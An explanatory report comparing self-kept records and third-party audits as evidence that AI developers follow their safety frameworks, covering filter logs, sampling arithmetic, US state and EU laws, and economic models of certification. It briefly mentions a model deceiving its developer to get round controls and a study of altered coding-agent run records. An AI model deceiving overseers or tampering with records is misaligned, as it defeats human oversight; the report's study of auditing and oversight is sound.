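# Self-Kept Records and Third-Party Attestation as Evidence of AI Safety Practice

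## What counts as evidence of safety practice

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish how they test, guard and monitor those models. The central document is usually a safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tests for and which safeguards it applies at what point. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) noted in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that twelve companies had published one by May 2025. They added that it often remains unclear, even to a company's own board and many of its employees, whether the company follows its framework.

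An organisation can offer two kinds of evidence of its safety practice. A self-kept record is a log, report or file that the organisation makes and holds about its own conduct. A third-party attestation is a signed statement by an outside body that a claim about the organisation is true or that the organisation meets a standard. The two kinds may differ considerably in how often they reveal gaps between an organisation's stated and actual practice.

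### One claim, made checkable

A developer might state that "all traffic to this model passes a filter for biological weapons requests". Such a filter is typically a smaller model that reads each request and blocks those that would help someone make a weapon. Auditors would call it a control, meaning a specific measure to prevent or catch a failure. Real filters do lapse, as one did at Anthropic.

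The claim "our model is safe" is too vague to check. The claim that a filter screens the model's traffic is better, but still loose. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) says four things should be specified before anyone opens a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The filter claim might then say that every request to the model in March, whether from the public app, the developer interface, a cloud reseller or the company's own staff, went through version 3 of the filter before an answer went out. Writing the claim this way forces some awkward choices, such as whether "traffic" includes requests from staff or from a vetted biology laboratory with an exemption.

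Under Zhao's rule, a single authenticated request that skipped the filter contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires proof that the records capture every request and that every request went through the filter. Otherwise, the claim is undecidable. Auditing has a milder form of this asymmetry. Under *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing companies' financial controls from the US audit regulator PCAOB, an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works.

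The claim also covers only passage through the filter, not the filter's quality. Homewood and colleagues distinguish the two as compliance review (does the company follow its framework?) and adequacy review (is the framework, as the company applies it, enough for the risk?). A company that has a weak filter and describes it honestly has no gap in the sense used here, though it may have other problems.

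### Who is checking

The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020). In a first-party check, the organisation examines itself or its own product. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in what is being checked, such as a customer. ISO/IEC also puts regulators who protect consumers in this category. A third-party check comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest. If a company hires a consultant to run its internal audit but controls the work, the check is still first-party.

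In this vocabulary, to attest is to issue a statement that the object has been shown to meet the requirements. A company that attests to its own conduct makes a declaration. Certification is attestation by an outside body that an organisation, product or system meets a published standard, and it is usually valid for a fixed period. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) gives ISO 9001, the quality management standard, as one of the two most familiar examples. Accreditation is attestation by a higher authority that the certifying body is competent and impartial.

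ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and the definition doesn't mention fees. An auditor can therefore qualify as an independent third party even when the audited company chooses and pays it, a common arrangement called client-pays auditing. Readers who see "independent" on a certificate may wrongly assume that the auditor had no financial ties to the company.

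### Five kinds of evidence about the filter

A written policy proves that the company adopted a rule on a certain date, and it provides a standard against which the company's conduct can be compared. It may also be evidence of what auditors call design effectiveness, which is whether a control would do its job if competent people operated it as prescribed. It is no evidence of operating effectiveness, which is whether people did operate the control that way over a period.

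An internal log is the usual self-kept record of operation. The filter adds a line for each request it scores, with the time, the route, the score and the outcome. For the requests in it, such a log is very good evidence. The trouble is the requests that are not in it. If engineers opened a new route to the model and forgot to connect the filter, the filter's log would have no lines for that route and would look perfectly healthy. Zhao separates integrity from completeness for this reason: digital signatures can expose tampering with the entries that exist, but no field in a log reveals an event that nobody wrote down. To test completeness, someone has to compare the log with a second record that the filter does not write, such as the billing system's count of requests. (Staff requests carry no bill, so even that comparison has a hole.)

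In an internal audit, employees who do not run the filter check it. They can follow one request from the customer's screen through the servers, read the routing code, and run a sample of stored requests through the filter again. Rerunning requests is the strongest kind of test in the PCAOB's ranking, which rises from asking staff to watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. The PCAOB does not accept asking alone. Internal auditors can do all four on systems they know, but their report goes to management, which decides who else may read it. Internal audit also seems rare in this field. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found it almost entirely absent from developers' frameworks. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for a sentence that places its framework under the company's general governance, which includes internal audit.

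In an outside attestation based on documents, a firm reads the policy, samples the log, may interview the filter team, and signs its conclusion. The strength of this evidence depends first on the level of assurance. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, describes two levels, neither of which is a guarantee. For reasonable assurance, the firm gathers enough evidence to state that, in its opinion, the traffic passed the filter. For limited assurance, it runs fewer or different tests, or takes smaller samples, and concludes only that it found nothing to suggest otherwise.

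Under *AS 2201*, an auditor can call a control effective even if it sometimes fails. An auditor who applied that test to the filter could correctly issue a clean report, meaning one that states no significant exception, even if some traffic had bypassed the filter and the company's claim about "all" traffic was therefore false.

The attestation also depends on information the company provides. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the companion standard on audit evidence, auditors must test company-produced information for accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over it, but are not expected to be experts in authenticating documents. An attestation may also cover only whether the company followed its procedures. In 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* described Anthropic's commitment to outside review as covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

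The last kind, an outside test of the running system, needs no documents. A tester opens ordinary accounts, sends requests that the filter ought to stop, and checks the responses. Of the five kinds, this is the most direct evidence of whether a stranger can get weapons help from the model today, but it is only indirect evidence for the claim about the filter. A refusal may come from the model's own training, with no filter running. If the model answers, the filter may have checked the request and failed to flag it, in which case the request did "pass a filter", as claimed. The tester needs some inside access to tell whether the filter ran. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes the ability to switch such filters on and off in the access for even the lightest audit it proposes.

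### Three ways practice departs from the statement

The gap may exist because nobody ever built the filter for some or all of the traffic. The filter may also have worked and then lapsed without anyone noticing, for example when an update changed a routing rule and one group of customers began to bypass it. Or somebody may have known that the filter was off and hidden the fact. These categories can overlap, since an unnoticed lapse becomes a concealed failure once an engineer finds it and a manager decides to keep quiet.

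| Evidence | Nobody built it | It lapsed unnoticed | Someone knew and hid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | No | No | No |
| Internal log | Only by comparison with another count of traffic | Yes, if entries continue through the lapse and someone reads them | Only if the entries survive and reach a reader outside the group that is hiding it |
| Internal audit | Probably, from the routing code | Probably, for the periods it samples | Perhaps, but management controls the report |
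| Outside attestation from documents | Sometimes, if the paperwork has visible holes | If the sample happens to include the lapse | Rarely |
| Outside test | Signs of it, on routes the tester can reach | Signs of it, if the test falls during the lapse | Signs of it, unless staff recognise the tester |

No single kind of evidence is best for detecting every failure. Suppose a filter stops working for three days and is then restored. A continuous log may record the whole lapse to the minute, but an outside test the following week would miss it, as would an attestation whose sample didn't include those days. If a staff-only route never had a filter, the log wouldn't show the problem and an outside tester would have no account to access the route, but an internal auditor reading the code might find the problem in an afternoon.

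Concealment is harder to detect than error because the people who keep the record have a reason to edit it, or to steer the auditor towards the routes that work. Brundage and colleagues base their four proposed levels of audit on this difference between error and deception. An audit at the lowest level usually takes weeks, accepts the company's representations largely at face value, and can miss differences between documentation and actual practice. The next level takes months and includes interviewing staff and re-running some of the company's own tests. It can find such differences in the areas it examines, but not a long-running effort to hide something. The two levels that address deliberate deception were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026.

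Interviews may reveal concealed problems better than documents do. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told reviewers about problems they had not shared with upper management, but also list self-censorship as a difficulty. How well interviews work presumably depends on who is hiding what, and from whom.

### Detection rate

A check's detection rate is the share of real gaps it finds. If forty routes to various companies' models have no working filter and auditors report six of them, the detection rate is 15%. Someone who had only the audit reports couldn't calculate that rate, because none of the reports include the total of forty.

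The main obstacle to judging safety practice from ordinary audit results is that they don't show how many lapses went undetected. A clean report is consistent with both a sound control and a gap that the auditor missed. Counts of findings do not help much either, because a company whose own logs turn up thirty lapses may have worse practice than its rival or may just be looking harder. Estimating the true number of lapses requires a measurement that does not depend on the organisation or its chosen auditor. To test a filter on requests, for example, a researcher could hold accounts on every public access route and send test requests at random hours for a year. Another option is to compare the filter's log with a cloud provider's count of requests, though this covers only the traffic that the provider carries. Having a second auditor read the same files would not be enough, since both auditors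 could miss the same missing entries.

An inspector can easily measure a factory's emissions independently by putting another probe in the chimney. Outsiders have no equivalent for most of what an AI company does internally, so the best figures on how often checks detect failures come from other fields. A single detection rate can also mislead. If a check finds most accidental lapses but almost no concealed failures, its average rate depends on how many of each occurred.

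### The first case for each side

One argument for self-kept records is that logs run day and night, so they capture more detail than an outside reviewer can gather on visits. The people who keep them also know which routes exist and what a strange entry means. AI systems change so quickly that, as Brundage and colleagues concede, an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finds that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Giving outsiders deep access also creates a security risk. And a weak outside check may be worse than a modest one that is honestly labelled. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly constructed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

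Outside reviewers, however, have less reason to judge a developer's safeguards favorably. A developer that decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient also wants to release its product, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Close-knit teams also talk themselves out of doubts. A 2026 commentary in Fortune argued by analogy that Boeing is not allowed to decide alone whether a plane with a structural problem may fly. An audit may also help before it begins, since employees tend to perform better when they expect one, according to research cited by Homewood and colleagues.

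The arguments for self-kept records and for third-party attestation are both plausible, and they partly address different questions. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) describes the choice as a trade of access for credibility. The PCAOB rule on evidence favors sources that are both knowledgeable and independent of the company, but such sources are hard to find in AI. How the trade works out in practice is an empirical question, and studies of auditing and self-reporting vary enormously in how well they can answer it.

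Four questions help in reading these studies. The first is what the study used as the truth. If it used another document from the same company, it measures consistency. The second is who chose and paid the checker. An auditor who depends on the client for next year's fee may see a gap and leave it out, and outsiders can't tell this from failing to see it. The third is whether the checker could see the policy, a sample of the log, the whole log or the running system. Poor results from someone who saw only the policy don't show that outsiders with full access would do poorly. The fourth is what share of the gaps the check found. Many studies report how many problems auditors found, or how certified firms compare with uncertified ones, without reporting this share.

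## What AI laws and company frameworks accept as proof

Legislators have had to choose between self-kept records and third-party attestation with little evidence of how well either works at AI companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on documents that developers write about themselves, while Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly outside audit. The European Union's AI Act uses both kinds of proof. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, but no federal law requires them to do so.

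| Regime | What the developer must write | Who may see it | Must an outsider check? | Start | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | Public: framework and model reports, with redactions. State: the rest | No | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
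| New York RAISE Act | The same, with a framework "in detail" | The same | No | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report for the public and the state | Yes, every year | Act: 1 January 2027. Framework and audit: 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation and automatic logs | Authorities on request, and the outside assessor if there is one | Usually not | 2 August 2026 for most systems in the Act as adopted; the Commission later proposed a delay | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, for misleading the authorities |
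| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Technical documentation, risk assessments, incident reports | The EU's AI Office | Not under the Act; usually under a voluntary code | Duties: 2 August 2025. Fines: 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| White House accord | A roadmap for technical safety controls | Public announcement of the roadmap | Companies promise to hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 | None; the accord is voluntary |

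### California and New York: the developer's own documents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts most of its duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, such as the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. As written, a developer could meet that last requirement by reporting that none took part.

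Some of this material is never made public. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-related details, provided they describe the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

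If a developer's filter for biological weapons requests stopped working on one route for a week and nobody came to harm, incident reports probably wouldn't reveal it to the state. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most of the definition concerns harm that has already happened, such as a death that follows from stolen model weights. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, late changes to the bill narrowed some categories to actual harm.

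The lapse could still be a violation. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) lists a developer's breach of its own framework among the grounds for a penalty, along with false statements about risk and failure to publish. But someone would have to report the lapse to the attorney general, and the section on frameworks does not require developers to keep an operating log that could prove it.

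The ban on false statements covers only materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how the company manages it, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who saw no problems in a log and announced that all traffic passed the filter might well be exempt, even if the log omitted all traffic on one route. The statute leaves courts to decide how much checking makes such a belief reasonable.

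According to the same Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, though penalties for several violations could add up. Penalizing companies for breaching their own frameworks may also encourage them to write vaguer ones, which are harder to breach.

New York's legislators may have seen this problem. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. The act also requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*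 that the law gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, so more specific requirements could follow without new legislation.

In other ways the final New York law is weaker than the original. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which compares the state laws, notes that New York also lacks California's protections for whistleblowers. Those protections matter especially for concealed failures, because if managers know that a filter is off and keep quiet, an employee may be the only person who can tell the state.

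### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The size of that move depends on the terms of the audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to retain a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's section on frameworks. That section requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the auditor must check a developer's practice against its framework, not just confirm that the document exists. The audit doesn't cover incident reporting, which is in a different section. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first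 qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later.

The rules on independence let the developer pay its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the developer can replace the auditor every year. The Act does not limit how many years one firm may serve or expressly bar the auditor from selling the developer other services. The auditor must disclose its procedures for managing conflicts of interest and any conflicts of the people who worked on the audit.

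The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't mention staff interviews or tests on the running system. An auditor could argue that both are reasonably necessary, but a developer could read "materials" to mean only documents. If the developers' reading prevails, the Illinois audit will mostly be an attestation based on documents, which is poorly suited to finding concealed failures.

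The resulting report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, assess internal controls in detail, explain the method, and carry the lead auditor's signature. A week without a filter on a minor route might not count as a material deviation. The Act doesn't specify whether the auditor should give reasonable or limited assurance, so two clean reports could rest on very different amounts of work.

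Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. DLA Piper notes that no provision gives the state an explicit right to see the unredacted version, so the developer initially decides what to withhold from a report about its own failings. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor, so the first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

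Developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, including failure to have the audit done, and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, although other laws, such as those on fraud, might apply.

Illinois state senator John Curran complained that nothing in the state's AI bill would stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then required auditors to have competence and experience in employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety. TechNet, an industry group, still objected that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection has some force, because the Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards". Financial auditors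 have such standards, but there is no accepted rule for how many filter requests to sample.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the first compulsory one. This could improve practice by giving companies a reason to find and fix their gaps early. It could also mean that the worst findings never appear in a public report.

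### States that are building the auditing profession

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that address who may audit. Neither requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

SB 813 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) creates a status called "independent verification organization". The status is close to accreditation because a state agency would vouch for the auditor's competence. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses, but the fee must be at market rates and can't depend on the result. The organisation could lose its designation for misrepresentations in its audit reports, conflicts of interest, or lapses in its own cybersecurity. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the scheme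 as voluntary.

The companion law bars anyone not on a state registry from selling or conducting covered AI audits from 1 January 2029, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state may remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a client during an audit. Earlier drafts also barred them from taking such a job for twelve months afterwards, but the final digest no longer mentions this restriction.

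California will have sanctions for bad auditors but won't require frontier developers to use one, while Illinois requires developers to use an auditor but has no sanctions for bad ones. The timing is also awkward, because Illinois audits can begin a year before California's registry has to open.

Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on the Illinois and California bills, expects Virginia to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

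### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, separates AI systems for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants, from the general-purpose models that frontier developers train. For most high-risk systems, the provider checks its own compliance without outside review, a procedure Annex VI calls internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that its design process and later monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration that the system conforms to the Act.

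Annex VII requires assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority. It examines the quality system and the documentation, can require more tests or run them itself, and carries out periodic audits. The Act reserves this procedure mainly for biometric systems, such as face recognition, and providers of those systems may choose internal control instead if they have fully applied the EU's harmonised standards. AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices, goes through that product's assessment.

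The Act is stricter about raw records than the American state laws. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years. If a provider kept logs only for the minimum period, an auditor who came once a year would find half of the year's logs gone. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

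Separate rules for frontier models took effect on 2 August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Act does not require them to hire an auditor, but since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, has been able to demand documents. If the documents are not enough, or if the Office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. Unlike in the Illinois audit, the developer does not choose or hire these experts. A company with €10 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to €300 million for misleading the AI Office.

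Companies can show they meet the rules by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories with systemic-risk models promise to have qualified independent evaluators test those models, in addition to running their own tests. The Code makes exceptions for a model that is at least as safe as a comparable model whose risks the company has already assessed, and for a company that has searched early and openly for qualified evaluators and found none. These evaluators mostly test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, so they might not notice if the company had skipped a step in its own framework.

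### Federal promises and the FRONTIER Act

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments without dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed in early December. By 31 December, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

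Under this schedule, the companies hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the literal terms of its pledge by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31. The schedule also doesn't specify what the auditors will examine, how much they may see, or whether anyone outside the company will read their findings.

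Binding federal audit requirements are still only proposals. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. The bill was before Congress in mid-September 2026, when Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed parts of it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Two members of Congress have also released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license the auditors. In Illinois, the state agency may accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state rule, but only if the federal rule requires equivalent outside audits.

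### What the companies promise

Company frameworks have tended to let the company set the terms of outside review. In its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to commission an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised outside tests of a model's dangerous capabilities if it judged that a release warranted them and if such tests were available and feasible. An outsider would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken a promise with so many conditions. Anthropic's promise was easier to check because it specified how often the review would happen.

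California's SB 53 now requires a large developer to carry out a yearly outside review if its published framework includes one. But the developer can legally drop the review by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Trust, verification and bad audits

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the fullest defence of California's approach. It argues that regulating early may lock in bad policy, but waiting may leave the public exposed. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state lets them design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. Lawmakers can later use the evidence to decide what to require.

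SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and reviews incident reports, but the sections on frameworks and incidents give it no right to inspect logs or test models. Singer and colleagues themselves write that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Some contributors have since taken jobs with a stake in the matter, including one writer now at Anthropic, another at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser at OpenAI.

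More outside assessment would not necessarily fix this. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and add expertise, but warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend. People also disagree about which risks matter most, and it is hard to predict how customers will use or misuse a model. These problems matter less for a compliance review, such as the Illinois audit, than for a review of whether the safeguards are adequate.

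The Center's earlier warning that a badly built system could protect companies more than people applies to California's SB 813. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could bring a clean report to court as evidence that it took care.

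## What theory predicts about records and auditors

A court that receives a clean report as evidence of care would need to know how often companies with gaps in their safety practices also get clean reports. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have studied versions of this problem for decades, mostly for loans and financial records. Their models show what determines the value of a record or an audit.

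### How much inspection deters cheating

Suppose a company saves an amount g by skipping a control. An inspector visits with probability q, notices the missing control with probability d (the detection rate), and imposes a penalty F. A company that skips the control can expect to lose q × d × F. If it cares only about money, it will keep the control when this expected loss is at least g. With g = 1, F = 10 and d = 0.4, the inspector has to visit at least one company in four (q ≥ 0.25).

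If d falls to 0.1, the inspector has to visit every company. Below that, even visiting every company is not enough at the same penalty. Under Illinois's yearly audits, q is 1, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. If the audits find 40% of gaps, a developer that skips a control faces an expected fine of at most $400,000. Some controls probably cost more than that to run, although lawsuits and lost customers would add to the real penalty.

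This calculation applies to deliberate violations. A company doesn't choose to have a lapse it hasn't noticed, so a penalty can prevent such lapses only by giving it a reason to look for them itself.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a firm that knows how well its project did and an investor who can find out only through a costly check. If the rule for checking is fixed in advance, the best contract resembles a bond, in which the firm promises a set payment and the investor checks only if the firm reports that it can't pay. The check is needed then because a firm might invent bad news to pay less. An AI developer is tempted to invent good news instead, because reporting that a broken filter works saves it money. By Townsend's logic, inspectors would therefore check developers that report no trouble. Under California's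 SB 53, however, the state gets an alert when a developer reports an incident but not when it reports nothing.

Townsend also showed that random checks can do better than fixed ones, because the threat of a check can keep a firm honest with fewer checks. But in his model every check reveals the truth, so d is 1, and he notes that the model has no independent auditors. Real auditors can miss problems, and some have reasons to overlook them.

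### What a sample can find

Auditors often examine a sample, as they do for SOC 2 reports, the security attestations that many technology companies buy. If a share p of all items are failures, n randomly chosen items are all sound with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Failure rate | Chance with 25 items | Chance with 60 items | Chance with 149 items | Items needed for a 95% chance |
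|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 29 |
| 2% | 40% | 70% | 95% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 14% | 2,995 |

If a control fails rarely, at a rate p, an auditor needs to sample roughly 3/p items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Software can check a simple rule on every line of a log, so small samples are mainly a problem for controls that a person has to judge, such as whether a safety review was thorough. How the auditor draws the sample also matters, because failures often cluster. If a filter was off for three days in a year and the auditor examines 25 days chosen at random, the chance of including any of the three is only about 19%.

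The formula assumes that the auditor picks items at random. If the company picks, it can hand over 149 sound items, and the auditor has no chance of finding a failure. Predictable choices by the auditor are nearly as bad. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, points out that whoever keeps a log can tamper freely with any entry they know nobody will audit.

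The formula also fails when entries are missing from the log. Suppose 2% of requests skipped the filter, but 90% of those were never logged. The failure rate within the log is then about 0.2%, and a sample of 149 lines has a 26% chance of including a failure, rather than 95%. If none of the skipped requests were logged, the auditor could read the entire log without finding a failure. To avoid this, the auditor can draw the 149 requests from an outside record, such as a cloud provider's, and look for each one in the filter's log.

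### How much a clean report should reassure

Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies have a serious gap. An audit finds 40% of the gaps and wrongly flags 5% of the sound companies.

| | Flagged | Clean report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious gap | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Sound | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Of the 880 companies with clean reports, 120 have a gap, so a clean report lowers the chance of a gap only from 20% to about 14%. An adverse report is far more informative, since 80 of the 120 flagged companies, or 67%, have a gap. If the audit found 90% of gaps, a clean report would lower the chance to under 3%. If it found only 5%, it would flag companies with and without gaps at the same rate, and its reports would give no information about which companies have them.

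A second clean report lowers the chance from 14% to 9%, but only if the two auditors' mistakes are unrelated.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of realistic error rates in spotting altered records. The experiment took the records that coding agents' software had kept of 115 runs, made a copy of each with one careful alteration, and asked readers which records had been altered. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% and 10%. If a fifth of all records were altered, a record that the AI reader did not flag would still have a 12% chance of being altered, and one that a human group did not flag would have a 15% chance. An auditor at a company can ask questions and request more files, which these readers could not, so the rates may not carry over.

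### Who pays for the report

According to a well-known argument, companies will reveal the truth even if no law requires it. Suppose five companies know what share of their traffic passes a filter: 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. Customers don't know which company has which figure, so they assume the average, 60%, for any company that stays silent. The companies at 100% and 80% gain by publishing. The other three now average 40%, so the company at 60% publishes too. The last two average 30%, so the company at 40% follows. The company at 20% can stay silent, but customers can then infer its figure.

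Asseyer and Weksler credit this "unravelling" argument to several economists, including Grossman and Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981. The argument requires statements that customers can verify. If they can't, the company at 20% will also publish "100%", and customers will have no reason to believe the company that really is at 100%. A fine for false statements solves this only if detection is likely enough and the fine large enough to deter lying. Customers also have less reason to assume the worst about a silent company if they think it may never have measured its coverage.

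A certifier can supply the missing verification, but may earn more by revealing little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that in some markets a certifier without competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality meets a minimal standard.

The five companies show how this can happen. Suppose customers will pay $1,000 for each percentage point of coverage they expect. If the certifier passes all five, each certified company looks average and earns $60,000. A company without a certificate looks like the worst and earns $20,000. The certifier can therefore charge each company $40,000, or $200,000 in total, for a certificate that says nothing about which is better. If it published exact figures and charged everyone the same price, it could earn at most $90,000, by charging the top three $30,000 each. (Customers would value the other two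 at $30,000 on average, so the company at 60% would pay no more than $30,000 to stand apart from them.)

Pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory typically keep exact test results confidential, according to *Coarse Grades*. Certification may still do some good. In the model from *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001), a certifier gives sellers more reason to improve quality, though less than they would have if buyers could observe quality directly.

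Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. By contrast, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modelled credit rating agencies, which companies pay to rate their debt. In their model, two agencies can serve investors worse than one, because a company can shop around and buy only the most favourable rating. The difference between these findings seems to depend on whether the client can withhold a bad result.

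Shopping for auditors makes a clean report weaker evidence even if every auditor is honest. In the earlier example, an audit finds 40% of gaps, so a company with a gap has a 60% chance of a clean report from one auditor. If the company can try up to three auditors and quietly discard bad reports, its chance of getting at least one clean report rises to 94%, assuming the auditors' mistakes are unrelated. If every company did this, 19% of those with a clean report would have a gap, almost the same as the 20% before any audit.

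Bolton and colleagues propose that clients pay before they learn the rating, and that every rating be published. The Illinois Act's rules on fees and publication are similar, but a developer could still have several firms run private trial audits and then hire the most lenient.

But an auditor's reputation gives it a reason to report honestly. Suppose an auditor earns a fee f for signing a false report but loses future business worth R if the truth comes out, which happens with probability c. Honesty is at least as profitable when c × R is at least f. If one false report in twenty comes to light, the future business must be worth at least twenty times the fee. An accounting firm with thousands of clients would easily meet that condition. A specialist that depends on a handful of frontier developers might not, especially if those developers don't mind hiring a lenient auditor.

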